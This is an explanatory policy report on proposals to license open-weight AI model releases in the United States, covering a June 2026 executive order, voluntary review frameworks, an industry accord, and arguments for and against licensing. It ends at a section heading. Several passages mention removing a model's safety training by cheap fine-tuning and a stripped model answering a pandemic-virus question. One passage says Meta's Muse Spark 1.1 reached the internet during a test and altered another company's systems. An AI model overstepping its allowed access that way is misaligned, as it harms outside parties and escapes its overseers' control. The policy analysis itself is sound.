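# Licensing powerful open-weight AI models in the United States: safety tests, training audits and chip-access terms

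## Open-weight models and the US rules that apply to them now

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of the best-known open-weight models, and Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have also published some.

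As of early December 2026, no US rule in force requires developers to get government permission before publishing model weights. For much of the year, officials, legislators and companies have argued about whether to adopt one and what it could require. The options include safety tests before release, audits of training data, and conditions on the sale of advanced chips.

### What publishing weights does

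A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The program converts the text to numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, and adds up the results, layer after layer. How to do this calculation is mostly public knowledge. The difference between a good model and a useless one lies largely in the values of the weights, which a developer finds by training. A computer starts with random weights, predicts a piece of text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across trillions of words.

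Training at the frontier ties up enormous numbers of chips for weeks or months. Copying the result is cheap. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes; one with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, fills 500. Either fits on a portable drive. (Running the larger one still takes a server with several costly chips, so "anyone can run it" really means anyone who can buy or rent the hardware.)

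Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge. The developer cannot see the prompts or close an abusive user's account. Companies that sell closed models usually run separate filters that check users' prompts and the model's answers, but someone who downloads the weights can leave these filters out.

Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune an open model on its own discharge notes. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did, and it works just as well on behaviour that the developer wanted to keep. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests largely by fine-tuning it, and other people can remove those refusals with further fine-tuning.

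Distillation, by contrast, does not require the weights. A developer sends a large number of prompts to one model, the "teacher", collects the answers, and trains a second model, the "student", to reproduce them. The student gains some of the teacher's ability at a far lower cost than developing it from scratch. Anyone with paid access to a closed model can attempt this, so American companies complain about it, and some proposals would have an auditor check how a developer trained its model before the government allows the model's release.

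Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible in practice, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats described a Commerce Department export-control directive of June 12, 2026, that forced Anthropic to take its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Anthropic could comply because the weights sat on servers it controlled. Had it published them, it could have deleted its own copy and asked hosting sites to delete theirs, but copies already downloaded would have kept working. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force (an interagency group that President Trump announced in October), made a similar point on television that month. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, he warned that open-source models,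 once out in the "digital atmosphere", can serve good or "nefarious" purposes. Any condition that a government wants to place on an open-weight release therefore has to take effect before the weights are uploaded.

### Licenses, user terms and export control

The word "license" has two meanings in this debate, and people confuse them. Developers who publish weights nearly always attach what they call a license, which sets out what the copyright holder allows. Meta's license for its Llama models, for instance, bars a list of uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. "User terms" is a less confusing name. These terms are private law, so the developer may sue anyone who breaks them, and the government has no part in it.

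A government license is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A release license would be permission to publish a model's weights. It could be conditional, meaning valid only while the developer meets stated duties such as testing or reporting. Congress has not created a release license, and no agency operates one.

Export control is the closest thing the United States has to a licensing system for AI models. It is the body of law that restricts transfers of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of the system for commercial technology through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company that wants to ship a controlled item to a restricted destination applies to BIS for a license, which BIS may refuse or grant with conditions. BIS requires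 licenses for many exports of advanced chips, which a new rule addressed in November 2026. In January 2025 BIS also issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but that May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

US export controls mostly do not cover open-weight releases, even though posting a file on the open internet makes it available to foreign persons everywhere. The published exclusion in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempts most information and software already made public. Whether officials could bypass the exclusion is a contested legal question, but for now it is the working rule for developers.

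### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The main federal policy on releasing powerful models is Executive Order 14409, a directive from the president to federal agencies. Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending government and private computer networks. Section 3 deals with new models, and Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to carry it out.

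Under section 3(a), those agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has reached the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". The definition covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. Section 3(a) does not distinguish open models from closed ones.

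Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and security protections, and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early so they can use it to harden critical infrastructure.

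Under the order's text, the 30 days run up to the date on which the developer plans to release the model to those other trusted partners, which is earlier than the public release that press accounts often describe. The order's timing therefore implies a staged release, in which the government sees the model first, then selected companies, then perhaps everyone. That sequence suits a company that sells access and can widen it customer by customer, but it fits an open-weight release less well. A developer could still lend its weights privately to the government and a few partners before publishing them, but after publication there are no further stages to manage.

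Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), agencies may not read section 3 as a basis for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covers every stage from building a new model to its publication and distribution, which plainly includes releasing open weights. The order therefore gives officials no basis for requiring a developer to get permission before uploading a model.

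Section 3(c) withholds a licensing power, but it does not forbid agencies to use powers they have from other sources. Under section 5(a), nothing in the order impairs authority that a law grants to a department or its head. Commerce issued its directive to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, as an export control outside section 3. Section 3(c) is therefore not a promise to developers that no part of the government will ever require a license.

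The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form, but the title of its client alert refers to "mandatory implications". The firm takes the order seriously because it provides for classified benchmarks at the NSA and a review window that the government manages, and because the administration had not previously engaged directly with evaluating frontier models before their release. In May the Commerce Department had already announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

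### Open models under the voluntary framework

The order left the details to the agencies, which chose to exclude open models, at least at first. On August 4, White House staff presented the finished framework to AI companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The word "closed-source" does not appear in the order. The same people said that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk, and that it includes a statement that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once they are released.

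Axios also reported that during the 30-day review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of everyone who accessed it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. The access limits seem hard to apply unchanged to a model whose developer plans to release the weights publicly a month later, though they might still make sense as protection against theft before release.

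Two other reports from that week also describe the exemption, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Mitchell adds that officials told the companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the vetting plan to open-weight models, so the exemption was provisional from the day the companies heard of it.

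On August 12, WIRED, citing people familiar with the discussions and a White House official, reported that the White House planned to extend its pre-release checks to open models once they match the capability of the most advanced closed systems. The change was expected within months. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a summary of the story on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the benchmark as models in the class of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. When iXBT published it on August 16, the White House had issued no revised text, public threshold, list of models or announcement, and the site cautioned against concluding that makers of open models had any duty to submit them.

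Under the plan WIRED's sources described, developers of open models would have been eligible for a voluntary review, but its threshold would have exempted every open model that trails the frontier. iXBT argues for including open models on the grounds that evaluating one before distribution matters far more than trying to restrict it afterwards. It also notes that passing a federal test would not settle whether a given installation is safe, because much depends on the network permissions, software tools and data that an operator connects to the model. Developers control some of those settings for closed models but none for open ones.

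It remains unclear whether the White House went through with the extension. The framework's text would show this, but it was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had reported on August 4 that only participating companies would receive the details. No one has to publish test results or disclose who takes part, so an open-weight developer could have gone through a review in October without the public learning of it.

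Officials' later statements do not resolve the matter. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that on November 24 a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive had been lobbying against "premature restrictions" on open weights, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice-President Vance had intervened to get him reinstated partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models. A government that holds this view is unlikely to have imposed a binding requirement on open developers, but it could easily have invited them to a voluntary review, so the statement is weak evidence on the narrower question.

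The secrecy has drawn criticism. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that some critics saw a licensing regime taking shape behind closed doors, and quoted Representative Lori Trahan, who argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Trahan co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Calling the current framework a licensing regime seems overstated as a matter of law, since a company that declines the review breaks no rule, but it partly describes the incentives companies face. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June gave other companies a new reason to want that.

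The Commerce Department's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on November 8 that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that, according to two former officials, its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If the government starts reviewing open models, outside researchers will have little to check its findings against, although they can examine the weights once the developer publishes them.

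### The White House accord of September 29

The administration added a second voluntary measure on September 29, when Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which makes the Grok models) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

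Baker Botts's *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies accepted. The companies promised to monitor, in training and in deployment, whether their models behave as intended in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team verifies that this monitoring works, outside auditors check it, and an independent board committee reads the audit reports and enforces repairs. No public body enforces the pact, which Trump called "morally binding".

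The companies have yet to fulfill most of these promises. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced a timetable, which CNA published in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, the signatories are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

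All the signatories except Anthropic, five of the six, have published open weights at some point, and none of the four layers, as the two law firms describe them, depends on whether a model is open. However, the accord only partly works for open releases. A company can monitor its model in training, and an auditor can check that it did, but the company can't monitor copies of an open-weight model that other people run. The accord also has no provision for the government to approve or delay a release. Its outside audits are the feature most likely to matter for later proposals, since a license with conditions would need a similar auditor.

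### Who must do what

California and New York have passed binding laws on frontier models. California's, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law applies to both open and closed models, and it does not require developers to get permission before releasing them. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

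The framework that companies saw in August concerned American developers' closed models, not foreign models. One source told Axios that China "doesn't care" about the US government's good graces. Another told Axios that restrictions on using Chinese models in the United States were a dispute over access and procurement that was still being negotiated separately.

| Developer | Federal license needed to release a model? | Voluntary arrangements | Binding duties |
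|---|---|---|---|
| US developer, closed model | No general requirement, though Commerce used export control to force Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 | May give the government up to 30 days' access; the six signatories have also promised the accord's controls and audits | California's reporting duties above its thresholds; New York's from 2027 |
| US developer, open-weight model | No | Outside the framework in early August 2026, with a plan to admit frontier-level models and no public confirmation since; signatories have the same accord promises | The same state duties; none to submit the model for federal testing |
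| Foreign developer | No | Unclear whether the framework is open to it; no foreign company signed the accord | No duty under the June order; limits on American use of Chinese models were still under negotiation in August 2026 |

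## The argument for requiring a license before release

People who want the government to check open-weight models before release rarely ask for a "license". They ask for mandatory testing, an evaluation gate, or a power to block unsafe models. But if a developer may not publish until an official or an approved evaluator says yes, the developer needs a license, whatever legislators call it. The argument for such a rule has four steps:

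1. People can use a capable enough model to do serious harm, above all through cyberattacks and biological weapons.
2. Anyone who has the weights can strip out the safeguards that the developer put in.
3. Nobody can recall published weights or monitor what people do with them.
4. So a government that wants any control over the model has to exercise it before release.

### Why the check would have to come first

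The evidence that people could do serious harm with open models comes mainly from hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Open models trailed by more on longer exercises, which require a model to chain many steps into a complete intrusion. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models could have today's cyber capabilities along with far graver biological and nuclear ones (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). His warning is one executive's forecast, and the institute measured performance on test tasks, not in real attacks.

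Few people dispute that users can remove the safeguards from today's open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, concedes that it sometimes takes minutes. He cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked, so the example is good evidence that safeguards come off and weak evidence about what a terrorist could do next. (Developers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and how long these last is a matter for testing.)

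The case for checking open models before release is stronger than the case for checking closed ones because open models can't be recalled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review delays a release by a month at a cost of $50 million, and that there is one chance in a thousand that the model is dangerous in a way the review would catch. If the model is closed, the developer can switch it off once the harm becomes obvious, after perhaps $1 billion of damage. The review then prevents $1 million of damage on average, much less than it costs. If the same model's weights are public, nobody can switch it off. If the damage reaches $100 billion, the same review prevents $100 million on average, twice what it costs.

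Nobody knows the real figures, and the result is sensitive to them. If people can already download an equally capable model, the danger added by the new release, its marginal risk, may be close to zero, and the review prevents almost nothing. Delay also does more harm if defenders need the model, as argued in the July 2026 industry letter published by Microsoft (2026).

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in his newsletter that most thinking about AI policy assumes a small number of companies run closed models, so that someone can intervene on their platforms by filtering requests or checking customers' identities. He wrote that powerful open models "completely change this".

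### What Amodei has asked for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of mandatory checks, and people often describe him as wanting to ban open models. He rejected that description in a statement Anthropic published on July 27, 2026. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

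Amodei wants controls that depend on risk. He supports mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering cyber dangers, biological dangers and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He thinks open models may be riskier because developers can hardly monitor or withdraw them, but he wants tests to determine how much riskier they are and whether developers can reduce the risk. Misuse is his second-greatest fear. His greatest is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States does, and he says that whether anyone publishes the weights is irrelevant to that danger.

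Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone "quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials", while defending a population takes years even when everything goes well. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American program that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. A software company can send out a patch in days, but vaccinating a country takes much longer, so attackers would have an advantage even if defenders had the same model. Amodei says rigorous testing should also answer the question of whether attackers would have the advantage, but it can answer only part of it. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps with a virus, but testing a model can't show how fast a country's factories and clinics could produce and distribute a vaccine.

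Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft. It proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with releases "blocked or reversed" if a model fails to meet high safety standards. The FAA can ground an aircraft type after a crash, but the new agency could not reverse the release of an open-weight model. It could only block the release beforehand.

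The plan that accompanied the essay does not quite fit open releases either. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) offers legislators several ways to stop or deter dangerous deployments. In one, an agency reads the developer's published reports and an independent evaluator's findings, and can seek fines, a ban on deploying further models, or, in extreme cases, limits on access to models already in use. To guard against abuse, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court for any of these. This sequence makes sense for a company that controls its own servers, but most of these remedies come too late if the company has published the weights. Amodei's July demand for testing before release would need a stricter control on release than this.

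### From a test to a license

The White House framework described in August was voluntary and left out open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objected to both features in Tech Policy Press on August 13. He argued that any reason the government has for supervising the safety controls on closed models also applies to open ones. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside tester's misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy wrote that it makes no sense to excuse version 1.2 from the testing that 1.1 needed just because Meta intends to give it away.

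MacCarthy also calls the framework "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate face the threat of export controls. That seems right for closed models. After Commerce froze Anthropic's models in June, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, and OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. The threat is much weaker for an open developer, because the government can't freeze weights once they are public, and the published exclusion keeps most public releases outside export control anyway. A voluntary review can work for closed models because the government can act afterwards if a company skips it. The government's inability to do this after an open release is the best reason to make the review mandatory and to give someone the power to refuse a release.

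MacCarthy accepts this consequence. He writes that the government must ban models that fail if reviews are to "have any teeth". He rejects the objection that a ban on downloadable files is unenforceable, arguing that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach all of these. He is probably right that a ban would deter ordinary companies, but it would do little to stop someone who already has a copy, which is the situation in the biological example.

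He is less persuasive on removable safeguards. He says the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out, since people can also remove them from closed models through distillation or fine-tuning. But a company that sells access to fine-tuning can inspect a customer's data and close the account. A reviewer of open weights would do better to assume that the safeguards are gone and test the model without them.

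Several proposals now go beyond voluntary testing, and they disagree about who can say no:

- OpenAI's June plan includes an outside evaluator who cannot block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research group. By September the company was asking Congress for mandatory rules with evaluation gates before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported.
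- Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- A bill from October would leave the decision to a judge. Mehr News Agency, relaying Reuters, reported that Commerce could ask a court to stop a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. No agency could halt a model on its own authority.
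- The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, comes closest to a license. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it: developers would give the NSA access before a model's first release, the NSA would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30 more, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

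These designs differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under an ordinary license, the developer cannot release the model until the government approves it. Under the Gottheimer bill, a developer may go ahead if the government misses its deadline, and under the October bill it may go ahead unless a judge intervenes. Developers have good reason to want those defaults, since an understaffed agency could otherwise hold up a harmless model for months. But open weights can't be recalled once they are published, so a release allowed by a missed deadline is as permanent as an approved one. The October bill's evaluators would also visit only periodically, so a developer could in principle finish a model and publish it between visits.

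A licensing system could offer options between refusing a release and allowing full publication. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions as models become more capable, and suggests that developers might eventually release some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also favors tiers, in which the degree of openness depends on a risk assessment.

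### Which models would need one

A licensing law must define which models it covers, since no one proposes licensing every small model that a student uploads. Legislators could base the definition on the computing power used in training, the abilities found in testing, or the model's rank among existing models.

Computing power is the easiest threshold to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training it. Training a standard language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or word fragment) of training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, and one with 400 billion weights needs about 3.6 × 10^25. The larger model would exceed the threshold of 10^25 that Anthropic proposes in its framework, but not California's 10^26.

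Computing power only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is, especially if the model is open. Amodei himself notes that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so a distilled model could be more capable than its operation count suggests. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 endorsement of the California law that the threshold might leave out some powerful models. The company's own framework would cover a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A lab that gives its models away may earn very little, so it would be exempt unless it met the spending threshold.

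A capability trigger applies to a model based on what it can do. The June order's secret cyber benchmarks are one example, and Anthropic expects that legislators may eventually need a capability threshold as the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls. This kind of trigger follows the safety argument most closely, but nobody knows whether it applies until the model exists. A low score may also only mean that the tester didn't try very hard, and a developer eager to publish has little reason to try harder.

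Under a rank trigger, the license covers only models at or near the top. Hassabis proposes something close to this in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A standards body would set benchmark thresholds for "Frontier-class" models and update them regularly. All other models would be exempt, and the regime could cover both open and closed models. Review would be voluntary at first, but models would later have to pass it before deployment in the US market. The August plan to review open models once they match the best closed ones also uses a rank trigger.

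Ranking models by capability is a rather poor way to decide which ones need a license. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open model could reach the hacking ability that alarmed officials in the spring and still escape review in the autumn because the closed models had improved further. It would be just as dangerous, except to the extent that defenders had used the time to prepare. Ranking a model only against other open models would make more sense, since it would identify releases that add to what people can already download. But each new release anywhere in the world would then raise the level of capability that triggers review. The most defensible approach is probably to use a low computing threshold to decide who must take the test and a capability threshold to decide who needs permission.

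### The investment argument, and who gains

Some people object to open models on economic grounds, whether or not the models are dangerous. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X on July 17 that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist" because in the end they "deter further AI capex", meaning investment in chips and data centers (reproduced in onusoz, 2026). The day before, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models.

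Ball had supplied the missing premise in June, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Labs recover the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If a free model of similar quality arrives sooner, labs have less time to recover that cost, and investors have less reason to pay for the next training run. Ball said the same premise counts against slow government reviews, because every week of delay also shortens that time.

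Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that free substitutes often move investment elsewhere without ending it. Linux copied many functions of commercial operating systems and became the base for Android and much of cloud computing. He argues that free models are little threat if customers still pay for frontier models, and that if customers stop paying, the premium wasn't worth it. This doesn't fully answer Ball, who could accept that customers will pay a premium but doubt that they will pay it long enough to cover the cost of a training run. Neither offers figures that would settle the question.

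Ball did not ask for a license. He dismissed talk of banning open source and said he might accept open models at K3's level of marginal risk. His argument also supports a different rule from Amodei's. A license that screens for danger would allow a cheap, harmless, excellent model, the kind most likely to take customers from OpenAI. To protect investment, the government would have to refuse safe models, which is protectionism.

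The companies that sell closed models would gain from either rule. Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese open models "would protect US AI companies from competition", though he denied that this was his aim. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported the accusation that Anthropic wants to shield its business. Even a neutral test would favor the incumbents. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

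Closed-model companies' commercial interest in licensing is a good reason to keep them from writing the thresholds, but it doesn't make the argument about recall wrong. Nvidia, the most vocal defender of open models, also has a commercial interest, because it sells the chips people need to run them.

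## The argument against licensing open releases

Most opponents of licensing made their case against a ban. In July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly considering barring Chinese models from the United States, and companies that build on open models responded with letters and essays. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, one expert said that "nobody in Washington is currently pushing to ban open-weight models" as such, because officials were worried about where the models came from. A license that the government could refuse would be milder than a ban, so arguments against a ban apply to it only in part.

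Aaron Ginn, one of the few who address licensing directly, wrote in the Washington Examiner that government "should not require federal permission before Americans can publish model weights". He also opposes holding developers liable indefinitely for what strangers build with their models, but he would require companies to be open about serious security incidents.

### The July letter

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026) is the best-known statement against restrictions. Its signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also want more computing power for startups and researchers, and investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks.

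They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but call prohibition the wrong response. They don't mention licensing, and they welcome "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Their disagreement with licensing is over timing. They want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas a check before release has to act on predicted harms. By the time a harm had been demonstrated, it would be too late to recall open weights.

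Twenty-five organizations signed the letter at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the French developer Mistral. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Microsoft then posted the letter on its own site and collected more names. By August 2 there were 235, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Microsoft's longer published list has about 270 names, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic declined to sign, The Straits Times reported.

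Signing the letter commits a company to little. After signing, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory evaluations, and Google signed even though the head of Google DeepMind wants reviews of frontier models to become compulsory. Neither position contradicts the letter, since a company can support a restriction it doesn't consider premature. The letter is good evidence that the industry opposes a ban, but it doesn't show that 270 organizations oppose licensing.

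### Competition and prices

The signatories' economic argument is that open models let a startup or a university use advanced AI without training its own model or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and move an adapted model between hosts. Sellers of closed models then have to compete with nearly free alternatives.

This counts against a license only if the license would keep good open models off the market, which would depend largely on which models it covered. The signatories themselves recommend keeping frontier models for frontier problems and using "efficient, specialized models everywhere else". A license limited to the most capable models would not cover those specialized models, so everyday tasks would stay cheap. It would reduce competition at the frontier, where there are few sellers and an open rival would do the most to lower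 prices.

Stout worries about that case. He argues that a ban would give a small group of American companies "a legally protected moat" and encourage them to lobby for more protection. He also doubts that Chinese labs are dumping, which means selling below cost to ruin competitors. Dumping normally pays only if the seller can raise prices later, and he finds it hard to see how a lab that gives its models away could do so. (It could stop publishing and charge for the next model, though customers could keep using the old one.)

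Open release can also entrench big companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), it may have both positive and negative effects on market concentration, which probably vary with how openly a developer releases the model. Stout describes one way it could entrench big companies, though he means it as a defense of free models. A company can profit by lowering the price of a product that people use alongside its own, because demand for its own product then grows.

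Nvidia is one example, because a license that reduced open releases could hurt it in several ways. Cheap models bring in chip buyers beyond the handful of leading developers, as The Straits Times notes, and Nvidia publishes its own open models, the Nemotron family, and owns Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Huang, is also under investigation. Two House committees questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours on December 1, partly about how advanced Nvidia chips had reached China, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

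These points don't refute the competition argument. Huang's position is milder than Ginn's. In a written statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, he supports open models but says that AI, open or closed, should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards".

### Outside scrutiny

Opponents of restrictions also argue that open models become safer because many people can examine them. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that open models "can help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety and security" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* compares open models with open-source software, which it considers more resilient than anything a single institution can produce privately.

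Open weights are only partly comparable to open-source software. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but weights are billions of numbers, and researchers learn about a model mostly by running it. Having the weights still helps them a great deal, because they can measure what happens inside the model, retrain it to uncover abilities its safeguards hid, and repeat an experiment years later without a company's consent.

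Published models are harder to repair than open-source software. When maintainers fix a bug in open-source software, users install the update because they want the bug gone. When researchers find that a published model gives useful help with a weapon, the developer can publish a safer version, but the people who wanted that help will keep the old one. Scrutiny after release therefore works best against flaws that harm the user, such as errors or hidden biases, and does little to prevent misuse.

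A second version of the argument, made by the signatories, is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, and that local open models may be the only economical way to detect phishing, review logs and triage threats at that scale. His examples are convincing, but those jobs are routine and probably don't need a model powerful enough to require a license. Finding unknown flaws in critical software does need one, and the government could give selected defenders early access, as it does under the June order, though small companies that weren't selected would be left out.

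Opponents could also apply the scrutiny argument to the licensing process itself. The June order's benchmarks are classified, so if officials refused a release based on those tests, outsiders could not check the model or the reason for the refusal.

### The cost of compliance

Two days before the Nvidia letter, more than 200 startups in the Little Tech Association wrote to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, they argued that restricting access to models could weaken startups and give the AI giants a monopoly. They were writing about an outright ban, but a licensing requirement could also favor large companies, though less obviously, because much of the cost of getting a license is the same for a developer of any size.

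Stout gives no figures for this cost, so these numbers are invented. If testing, lawyers and a secure facility cost $3 million per model, a company that spends $1 billion on a model would pay an extra 0.3 percent, while a startup that spends $10 million would pay an extra 30 percent. If the startup gives the weights away, it has no subscribers to pass the cost on to. Delay also hurts the startup more, since it may have only one product to sell.

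A threshold that exempts small developers would remove much of this burden, but it could also exempt a small lab with a dangerous distilled model, as could the thresholds Anthropic proposes. The government could pay for the tests, which would remove the direct cost but not the delay.

Modified models raise a harder problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that its users were increasingly publishing modified versions of existing ones. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. A license that covered only the original developer would not prevent this, while a license for every modified version would put hobbyists through the same process as Meta. The best answer is probably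 to license only the original model and test it without its safeguards, but this would miss abilities that someone adds later with specialist data.

### Moving the risk elsewhere

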